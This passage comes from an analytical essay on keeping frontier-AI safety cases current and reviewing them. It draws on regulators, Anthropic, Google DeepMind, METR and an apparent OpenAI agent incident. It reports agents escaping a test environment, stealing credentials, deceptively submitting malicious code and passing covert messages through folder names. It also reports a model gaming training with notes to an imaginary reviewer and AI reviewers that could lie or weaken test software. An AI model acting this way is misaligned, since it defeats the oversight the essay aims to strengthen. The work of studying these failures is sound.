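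This modular method requires designers to predict which parts will change and draw boundaries around them. That is easy for an AI developer, since the model changes far more often than the servers or the shutdown procedure. Writing the model's interface is harder. A monitoring module might guarantee that it detects sabotage, assuming the model writes down its real reasoning. The model's module then has to guarantee that the model does so, and the next RL run could make that guarantee false. Modules therefore save work on the parts of the system around the model, but the developer still has to retest the model.

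UL 4600, an American safety standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, requires the manufacturer to keep checking the safety case against experience on the road. The manufacturer links claims in the case to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a set limit. If the case claims that a car keeps a safe distance from pedestrians, the indicator might be how often the car passes closer than a metre. When that rate exceeds the limit, the claim is wrong and someone has to investigate, even if no car has hit anyone.

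AI developers could use similar indicators. Anthropic's safeguards depended on the assumption that the filters covered the conversations that needed them. An automatic count of unfiltered conversations, with a limit of zero, could have exposed the gap on the first day. But an indicator works only for problems that the developer can observe and that give some warning. It would probably miss a model that hides its sabotage, and it would come too late if the first failure it detected were a catastrophe.

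The third method is to get changes approved in advance. Makers of medical devices that use AI often want to retrain the software on new data, and a significant change can require a new submission to the FDA. Congress changed the law in 2022 to let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission.

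Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It should also set out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing the result and releasing the update, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. For example, the maker of software that finds fractures in X-ray images might plan to support a new brand of scanner. The protocol would state how many images from that scanner the test must include and what share of fractures the software must find. The manufacturer wouldn't release a version that failed the test.

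An AI company could write such a plan for routine updates, like a monthly RL run on coding tasks. The plan would limit how much the model's hacking skill may rise before the company has to write a new safety case. The FDA's approach works partly because each device has a stated purpose, so reviewers can tell when a change goes beyond it. A general-purpose model has no stated purpose that narrow, and training it to write better code may also make it better at attacking software. The company would therefore need to test for side effects as well as the intended improvement.

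Anthropic has tried a looser form of advance approval. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low and that this assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. METR reviewed the argument, but no regulator had to approve the scope.

### Anthropic's periodic risk reports

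Anthropic now publishes risk reports that cover many models. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a report every three to six months instead of one for every release. Each report covers all the models publicly available on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers an internal model if Anthropic has decided that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company meets this condition.

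If reports come six months apart and each is published a month after the period it covers, the latest one may describe the company as it was seven months earlier. At METR's doubling time, time horizons grow nearly fourfold in seven months. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered the period up to 15 July and came out on 14 August. Anthropic released Opus 5 between those dates, so the report did not have to cover it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "like quite a while". Anthropic says the delay lets its staff be more thorough because they don't have to add recent developments at short notice.

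The policy partly fills the gap by requiring extra analyses. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models. The policy does not quantify "significantly", so the timing depends on the company's judgement.

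The reports also help track changes to safeguards. When a report describes a protection, Anthropic promises either to keep it in place or to track and report noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. In that report, Anthropic must also review whether its decisions since the previous one to use risky new models internally still seem reasonable. A reader can therefore check one report against the next. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

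An earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to run a comprehensive round of tests at least every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it once finished three days late because its staff wanted more time to get the best performance out of the model. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024, explaining that the shorter one had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones and left less time to improve their methods.

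The three-day delay did little harm, and a rushed test can give false reassurance. But METR's estimate of the doubling time has since shortened, so a six-month interval now allows more change than it did in 2024. A company could address both concerns by running short automated tests every few weeks and thorough ones less often.

Anthropic also gave up a fixed safety margin. Its old policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models the company tested and the danger level. The company found that one set of tests had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict how far a model was from the danger level. It now estimates the distance informally, which is more honest than giving a number nobody can verify but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the margin has run out.

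Anthropic must get an external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report.

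A review can become outdated too. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the February report's argument that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It published two versions in May, the second accounting for changes Anthropic was expected to make, and promised another update if the final changes materially affected its opinion. By then Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

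### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk if the company took no precautions. For each level, the company sets a lower alert threshold, which should give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular tests will stay below the critical level.

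When the company finishes a round of training after pretraining, it runs a quicker check that compares the new version's general test scores, size and other characteristics with those of the last fully assessed version. The company does a new full assessment if the model has gained meaningful new abilities or improved materially, and the company believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

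Like a UL 4600 indicator, an alert threshold is supposed to give warning before anyone comes to harm. But the alert threshold relies mostly on tests, while the indicator measures what happens on the road. The framework also provides for monitoring after release. If an incident leads to a material update of a safety case, an internal body reviews the updated case.

An alert threshold becomes less useful once a model has reached it. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google's statement that Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google therefore needs another measurement to tell how close each new model is to the critical level.

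Google DeepMind can raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This may be sensible when the first threshold was too cautious, but it also makes it easy to dismiss an inconvenient warning, much as the Nimrod team closed a hazard by calling it tolerable. Google DeepMind could make this harder by stating in advance what evidence would justify a higher threshold, but its framework doesn't do so. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

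In their review of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case, Barrett and colleagues raised a problem with assuming that a model will stay below a threshold. The case relies on the claim that the model lacks situational awareness or stealth. But situational awareness makes a product more useful, so the company is trying to improve a skill whose absence supports its safety case. Barrett and colleagues wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

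### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. Before releasing a model in the EU, a company that has signed the code writes a model report for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies. The report has to justify accepting the risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

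If one of those conditions occurs, the company has to update the report. Other triggers include:

- further training, new tools or more computing power per answer that materially changes what the model can do
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- better test methods, or evidence that the old tests do not reflect real use

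These triggers cover most of the ways a safety case can become invalid. The third is especially useful because it includes other companies' models. If a competitor's model escapes from a test environment, a company with a similar model has to check whether its own safety case still holds.

When the company itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model. For other changes, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this. It doesn't have to repeat the parts of the old assessment that still apply, but it must keep a changelog explaining how and why the report changed. This is close to the change review described earlier, although the code doesn't require a list of everything the company carried over.

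The code also requires a company to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model is unchanged, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. The exception for unchanged models leaves a gap, because outsiders may learn to get more capability from an unchanged model. The company would then have to notice this itself and update the report under the other triggers.

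The report must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. This description is a little like the FDA's change plan, but it only informs the AI Office and doesn't get any change approved in advance.

Models similar to ones already assessed need less work. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar protections to the two smaller models, it has little more to do for them.

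To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the skills relevant to each risk, apart from negligible differences. It must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The reference model normally needs a full assessment of its own, but models released before the code was published in 2025 can also serve as reference models.

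These conditions require more than a general claim that two models are alike, and they would catch a small model that is unusually good at one dangerous skill. They don't fully prevent gradual drift, though. The code lets a company ignore minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and a model accepted this way could presumably become a reference model later if it met the other conditions.

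OpenAI (2026) includes model reporting under the code in its governance framework, so these rules already affect how at least one large developer works. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office can require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict or withdraw a model. The office prefers to start with technical discussions, so an out-of-date report may lead to questions long before it leads to a withdrawal.

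### Calculating how long a margin lasts

None of these rules tells a company how long a particular test result will remain useful. A simple calculation gives a first estimate. Suppose the danger level is *M* times the skill the testers measured, and the skill doubles every *D* months. The safety case is then valid after approval for:

*V* = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*M*) − testing time − review time

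If the danger level is four times the measured level and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the margin lasts for two doublings, or 7.2 months. The clock starts when the testers receive the model. If testing takes one month and review another, 5.2 months remain when the company approves the case. The result is sensitive to the inputs:

| Situation | True margin | Months until the danger level | Months left after testing and review |
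|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 4 times | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Skill doubles every 196 days, METR's slower estimate | 4 times | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| Danger level is only twice the measured level | 2 times | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Testers measured less than half the true skill (a factor of 2.3) | 1.7 times | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The calculation applies to a safety case meant to cover a company's next models as well, as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds do. It doesn't mean that an unchanged model becomes more skilled over time. Better tools and techniques can still make such a model more dangerous, but there is no reason to expect this to happen at METR's rate.

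It also assumes that the company can measure the skill and the danger level on the same scale. METR's scale is the length of technical tasks, and nobody has shown that a model becomes able to cause a catastrophe at a particular length. Skill at hacking or biology may grow faster or slower than the average.

Repeating the test doesn't renew the margin, because the danger level stays the same. In the basic example, the company has to start testing again after 5.2 months to have a new safety case ready when the old one expires. By then, its latest model is only two months of progress below the danger level. Testing and review take two months, so the new case would expire on the day the company approved it. The company therefore has to spend the first few months building the safeguards for a different argument.

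The calculation fails if capability jumps suddenly. A skill may double every 3.6 months on average but improve in uneven steps. A single RL run could use up the whole fourfold margin, and a new tool can have the same effect in an afternoon. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had about 2.4 times its time horizon. At METR's average rate, that much progress would take four and a half months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain, but a company that relied on the average could have lost nearly two-thirds of its margin in about a third of the time it expected the margin to last.

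A date alone is therefore a poor limit. The company should also specify which changes end the safety case immediately, such as any RL run, any new tool or any test score above a set level. The company then reviews any such change before using the new version, however many months remain before the date.

Offshore operators in Britain already have to review the whole safety case thoroughly at least every five years, and HSE has to accept a revised case before they make a material change to the installation. Five years is a reasonable limit for an oil platform because its steel corrodes at a rate inspectors can measure and it doesn't gain new abilities between inspections. An AI skill that doubled every 3.6 months would grow about 100,000-fold in that time.

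## Checking a safety case with few reviewers and with AI help

Few people are qualified to check a safety case for a frontier model, and they may have only weeks before the model changes. External reviewers, who do not work for the developer, therefore have to find the most serious faults first. AI can do part of the work, but somebody then has to check its output.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

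*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes such a review in unusual detail. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly four person-months in total. They worked from published documents, except that Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Between them they knew safety engineering, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before.

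They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, developed with John Rushby. It builds on Claims, Arguments, Evidence and aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Authors have to search for doubts, called defeaters, and justify accepting any they can't remove. They also have to spell out their "theories", reusable explanations of why a method supports a certain kind of claim. For the pressure cooker, a theory would explain when a burst test of 30 vessels is good evidence about the next one.

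The review had seven steps:

1. The team studied the method and the background.
2. Each member read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts.
3. They checked its scope, structure and logic. Two members took one branch of the argument each, then criticised each other's work.
4. They drew a model of the system.
5. They brainstormed ways the system could cause severe harm and worked out four in detail.
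6. They weighed the test results, read the cited literature and looked for counter-examples.
7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion.

Some of the faults were basic. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or published it as research. The case covered "internal deployment", which might mean use by Google DeepMind alone or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

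It was also unclear which system the case covered. The reviewers modelled the system as eleven components, including the AI model's memory and tools, the monitors, and the people who could intervene. Google DeepMind's tests covered only the AI model. The other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. If the model's instructions describe the company's network, for example, it doesn't have to work out where it is.

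Google DeepMind's stealth requirement rested on the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. The company cited "threat modelling and examples" in its diagram as evidence for this premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it.

Two accidents show that harmful software changes can get through ordinary checks without any stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

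The CrowdStrike example is stronger, since Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold. It holds even though Google DeepMind could reply that it was writing about deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur who can pass off an attack as a careless update doesn't need to be unusually stealthy. The top claim was also that the model could not cause severe harm at all, which covers more than sabotage.

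The reviewers also objected to the argument's use of "or". They thought a model with only stealth or only situational awareness could still do severe harm, so the company should show that both were missing.

In April 2026 they also described a scenario in which a safety researcher tests an AI agent in a badly configured sandbox, and the agent steals credentials and gets a foothold outside it. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. The details differ, but the similarity suggests that outsiders can identify realistic hazards without seeing a company's internal systems.

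The review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than Google DeepMind intended. They also praised the company for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

### Which steps were worth the time

The reviewers didn't call any step a waste of time. The one they found least useful was a formal weighing of the evidence, which compares how likely a result would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

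P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

A ratio of 1 means that the result doesn't help in deciding. The reviewers counted Google DeepMind's eleven awareness tests as about three distinct tests, because nine of them tested much the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file. If each test had a ratio of 1.5, eleven independent tests would give a combined ratio of about 86 (1.5<sup>11</sup>), which is strong support, but three would give only about 3.4 (1.5<sup>3</sup>).

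The two people who did this work said that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". The probabilities were too subjective, so they used verbal grades such as "weak confirmation" instead. They recommend trying it if time permits. Counting the distinct tests takes much less time and shows much of the problem.

The first reading was the best use of the reviewers' time. During it, they collectively noticed many of the faults that they later spent six weeks analysing, and the more experienced reviewers noticed more. They also spent time reconstructing material that the developer would normally supply, such as the system model and the list of ways to cause harm. With closer contact with the developer, they could have returned the case early and asked for the missing material.

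Most of their recommendations to developers would save reviewers this work. A developer should say which decision the case supports, describe the system and its users, identify the weakest parts of the argument and state what would invalidate it. It should also explain how it chose the pass marks for its tests and how it tried to bring out the model's full ability. If some evidence is confidential, the developer should say so and show it to trusted reviewers. The reviewers also want the company listed as the author instead of named employees, because people find it easier to criticise an organisation than a colleague.

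### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had more access to Anthropic, which until recently could veto what METR published. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. A small team received the unredacted report on 11 February, asked for more information on over two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones as a result. METR finished its updated review on 4 March, three weeks after receiving the report.

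Access mattered most for the survey of 16 researchers on whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior colleague. Three initially thought this was likely within three months, given better tools, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

In a later review, METR also reported that the lowest probability anyone could choose on the questionnaire was "<50% chance", so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was small. METR also learned that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a "no" even though that person had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Someone with only the published summary could have criticised the small sample but could not have found the miscount.

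METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but partly because the public had by then used the model for weeks or months without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model. The reviews therefore support Anthropic's conclusion more than its original grounds for it.

METR's later reviews differ in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers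 learned this on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the review covered, and Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

Anthropic could veto publication of the reviews of Opus 4.6 and the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. For the November review, Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether the missing information affected the findings. This is an improvement, although readers still can't check the redacted evidence.

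### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the three researchers could examine. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice, for a total of six days.

On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI provided many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators significantly expanded and revised their report after each return visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a less complete account without knowing how much was missing.

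To check whether the final set was complete, they chose 100 messages at random from the agents' secret message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. Reviewers of a safety case could use a similar test, for example by taking 100 recent incidents from a company's monitoring system and checking how many are in its hazard log.

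OpenAI set the range of dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions didn't cover how well the safeguards had worked or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. A safety case that relied on monitoring would need an explanation of that delay, but the outside investigators could not examine it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

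METR has said a full investigation could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed nine researchers but couldn't run the main model, which the company had locked away after the attack.

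The investigators also knew that a critical report might make companies less willing to invite outsiders, and METR acknowledges that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but reviewers who depend on invitations have a reason to soften their criticism even when nobody asks them to.

### Comparison with regulators and accident investigators

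| Review | People | Time | Access | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case | Six, part-time | 3 months | Published documents and one clarification | None |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | A small METR team | 3 weeks | Unredacted report and answers to questions | None; Anthropic could veto publication |
| Hugging Face attack | Three | 6 days on site | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers | None; OpenAI set the dates and could redact |
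| EPR reactor design (Britain) | Part of a regulator that now has over 600 staff | About 5 years | Design documents, analyses and the designers | The regulator can demand information and refuse permission |
| Air accident (US) | An agency of about 400, helped by the airline and manufacturer | Usually 1 to 2 years | Wreckage, flight recorders, records and witnesses | Investigators can issue subpoenas but can't ground aircraft |

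The difference in review time is partly reasonable. A reactor may run for 60 years, so a five-year review takes up a small part of its life, but a five-year review of an AI model would be useless. Short model lifetimes don't justify giving AI reviewers weaker powers, because a reviewer with six days needs compulsory access at least as much as one with five years.

American air accident investigators can make a manufacturer hand over documents, but a separate regulator decides whether the aircraft may fly. Governments could give AI reviewers a similar power to demand documents without first agreeing on who should be able to block a release.

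### What to check in a day, a week or a month

A reviewer who is short of time should start with checks that are quick and likely to find a decisive fault. Suppose that check 1 takes *t*<sub>1</sub> hours and has a probability *p*<sub>1</sub> of finding one, and that *t*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the same quantities for check 2. If the reviewer stops at the first decisive fault and the two results are independent, the expected time is:

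- *t*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*t*<sub>2</sub> with check 1 first
- *t*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)*t*<sub>1</sub> with check 2 first

Check 1 should therefore come first if *p*<sub>1</sub>/*t*<sub>1</sub>, its chance of finding a decisive fault divided by the hours it takes, is greater than *p*<sub>2</sub>/*t*<sub>2</sub>. Checking whether the author has defined the harm might take half an hour and have a 20 per cent chance of finding a decisive fault, which is 0.4 per hour. Repeating the main tests might take 40 hours and have a 50 per cent chance, which is about 0.01 per hour. These figures are guesses, but they differ so much that the order would stay the same even if they contained big errors.

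The reviews of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI suggest this order:

- In one day:
    - Find out which decision the case supports, which version of the system it covers and which harms it rules out. If any of these is missing, send the case back.
    - Choose the two or three premises that the conclusion depends on most, and spend an hour on each looking for a counter-example.
    - Read the author's reasons for accepting the most serious remaining doubts.
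- In one week, also:
    - List ways the system could cause harm before reading the developer's list, then compare the two.
    - Trace each important premise to its original evidence, such as the questionnaire behind a survey.
    - Count how many tests are really different, and check that the developer ran them on the right version.
    - Check a random sample of records for gaps.
- In one month, also:
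    - Repeat the most important tests with different tools.
    - Interview the people who operate the safeguards and watch them respond to a practice alert.
    - Write a counter-case, give it to the developer and examine the reply.
    - Weigh the evidence formally if there is time left.

After one day, the reviewer may have good grounds to reject the case but can't endorse it beyond saying that it has no obvious fault. After a month, the reviewer can say which claims have independent support and which still depend on the developer's word.

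If several people are available, they should first read the case separately, as the Google DeepMind reviewers did, so that they are less likely to all follow the first person to speak. The overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose one reader finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reader found half of the faults on the first reader's list, and so probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 20. Together the two readers found 16, so about four remain.

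Some faults are obvious to everyone, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The method can show that a case needs another reader, but not that the readers have found every fault.

### Using AI to draft and review safety cases

An AI model can write a long safety argument in minutes, but its speed doesn't indicate how often the argument is wrong. METR has tested a related skill by asking models to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people. The result may not apply exactly to safety cases, which have more facts to check, but a reviewer of either has to notice when a plausible step doesn't follow.

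The Hugging Face investigation shows how AI performs in a real review. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is about three-quarters of a word). Even if they averaged only two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours per transcript, or 65 working years for all of them. The investigators had six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

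The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third wrote a summary of an incident that didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials and a misleading description to submit malicious code. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It did not calculate an error rate, and the investigators expected that other mistakes remained.

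GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up roughly 5 per cent of the agents involved. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. AI companies may face the same problem when they use a model to review the safety case for its successor, or for itself. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case described a related danger, that a model helping to write the software that tests later models could quietly weaken that software. They rated the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising.

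A team can measure an AI's error rates on the kind of work the team does. It could plant 20 faults in an old safety case and ask the AI to find them. If the AI finds 18, its measured miss rate is 10 per cent, though with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones, because an AI that is good at spotting a missing definition may still overlook a false assumption about how staff respond to alarms.

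False alarms also matter when reviewers are scarce. Suppose the AI lists 200 possible defeaters, one in ten is real, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each. Checking them all takes 50 hours and finds 20 real defeaters. That may be worthwhile in a month-long review, but it is more time than one reviewer has in a one-week review. The team could instead ask the AI to rank the list, then check only the top 20.

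Still, finding defeaters is a better job for AI than approving a case. A person can check whether a reported defeater is real, but can't confirm that there are none without repeating the search. An AI told to draft an argument that a system is safe will also look for supporting evidence, which is the bias Leveson worried about in people. The AI may be more useful writing the counter-case, or helping the employee who writes the dissent under OpenAI's training rules.

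Using several different models would make it less likely that they all miss the same fault or collude. METR recommended that Anthropic do this, and have humans check the AI's judgements, for important reviews such as checking training tasks for bad incentives. The models may still have the same weaknesses, as separately written programs do.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proof avoids much of this problem because a simple program can check the result. An AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker tests every step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. An accepted proof is therefore valid even if the AI that wrote it is unreliable or dishonest. People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means.

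Writing such proofs by hand is very slow. Specialists needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls memory and access to hardware).

With AI, proofs could take much less work, but their value depends on what they establish. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code meets its full specification. A less ambitious proof might show only that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That would be valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it wouldn't cover larger inputs, and a program with no memory errors can still give wrong answers.

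Even a full proof relies on assumptions about the program's surroundings. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that the compiler correctly translated the source code into machine instructions.

For an AI company, proofs are most useful for the ordinary software around the model. Engineers could try to prove that a sandbox blocks every network connection except those on a list, or that a program never sends a request to the model without first passing it through a filter. A reviewer could then spend less time testing these parts. But a proof about the filtering program would not have closed the gap in Anthropic's biological filters if the contractors' conversations went through a different program. Someone would still have had to list every program that sends requests to the model.

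The Hugging Face attack shows why it matters which property engineers choose to prove. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they shared a server from which they could install software packages. They left messages by creating folders with meaningful names, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. A proof that the server had no memory errors would not have prevented this, because the server was working as designed. The engineers would have had to think of the relevant property, that one agent could not affect what another saw, and then prove it.

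Nobody can yet prove in this way that a frontier model is safe. A proof needs a precise statement of what the model must never do, and "never help anyone build a weapon" has no definition in terms of a neural network's numerical inputs and outputs. The same answer about chemistry may help a student or a terrorist. Even with a definition, someone would have to show how billions or trillions of parameters produce every possible answer. Proofs can strengthen the argument that a model can't escape its sandbox, but the company still needs other evidence about what happens when people use the model.

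### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that it is becoming unsafe for a manager to assume that a clear, well-organised safety case means someone at the company understands the system. In the past, people could hardly have written a good safety case without that understanding. An AI can now produce a coherent document that nobody understands, and time pressure means that fewer people examine it.

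They propose making understanding a separate part of the safety case, with two documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It has to show that the argument is logically consistent, rests on facts, and either agrees with outside knowledge or explains the difference. It also lists useful simplifications, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods", and argues that each is close enough to the truth. One might be treating test results as independent, which is harmless if the results are only slightly related but not if nine of eleven tests measure the same thing.

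The second document is about the person who decides. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand four things well enough:

- the decision
- why they have framed the decision in this way
- the system and its surroundings
- the argument that the system is safe

The decision-maker must be able to explain each one, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They also write down what they do not understand and whether it matters.

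With four subjects and five abilities, a full test needs at least 20 questions. At five minutes each, it would take less than two hours, short enough even for a rushed release. A question about prediction might be "What would happen if the filter stopped working for an hour?" For the 737 MAX, an examiner could have asked what the aircraft would do if its one active sensor failed and the pilots took ten seconds to react. Anyone who approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading about the hot duct could not have explained why it was acceptable.

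Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They played the roles involved and used Google DeepMind's safety case as a starting point. This led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to see how well it works when uncertainty is much greater and the stakes are higher. They concluded that in both examples they could describe the understanding needed and devise tests for it.

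But Barrett and colleagues never gave the tests to anyone, so they don't know how practical the tests are or whether the tests can distinguish a manager who understands the system from one who has memorised good answers. An AI could coach a manager for the tests as easily as it could draft the safety case. An examiner could make coaching less effective by choosing the questions on the day and asking follow-ups, but would need to understand the system well enough to judge the answers.

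Passing the test would not make the decision correct, because someone can understand an argument thoroughly and still share its mistakes. Failing it would still be informative. Barrett and colleagues point out that it may be useful to know that people can't understand a very advanced AI system. A manager who can't say what would make the safety case fail has a reason to delay the decision or ask for help, however well written the document is.

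## Deciding whether to proceed, wait or stop

A manager who understands a safety case still has to act on it, usually while it has gaps. The manager can accept the case anyway, limit the use, delay or stop. Suppose a company wants to give its coding assistant a web browser, and the red team has had time for only half of its planned attacks on the filter for web pages. The choices might look like this:

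- Accept: a named manager records why the untried attacks matter little, and everyone gets the browser.
- Limit: 200 employees get the browser, which opens only approved sites.
- Delay: the launch moves back two weeks while the red team finishes.
- Stop: the company drops the browser and keeps the old version.

Limiting use is often a good compromise when the gap in the safety case concerns particular users or tools. It helps much less when a few users, or the testers themselves, could cause the harm. A delay makes sense only if the company will learn or fix something in the meantime, so the manager should write down what that is and which result would end the wait.

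Stopping a training run can be a small step. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to fool its training process, for example by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. Anthropic noticed early, so it lost little work. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

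### Who pays for a wrong decision

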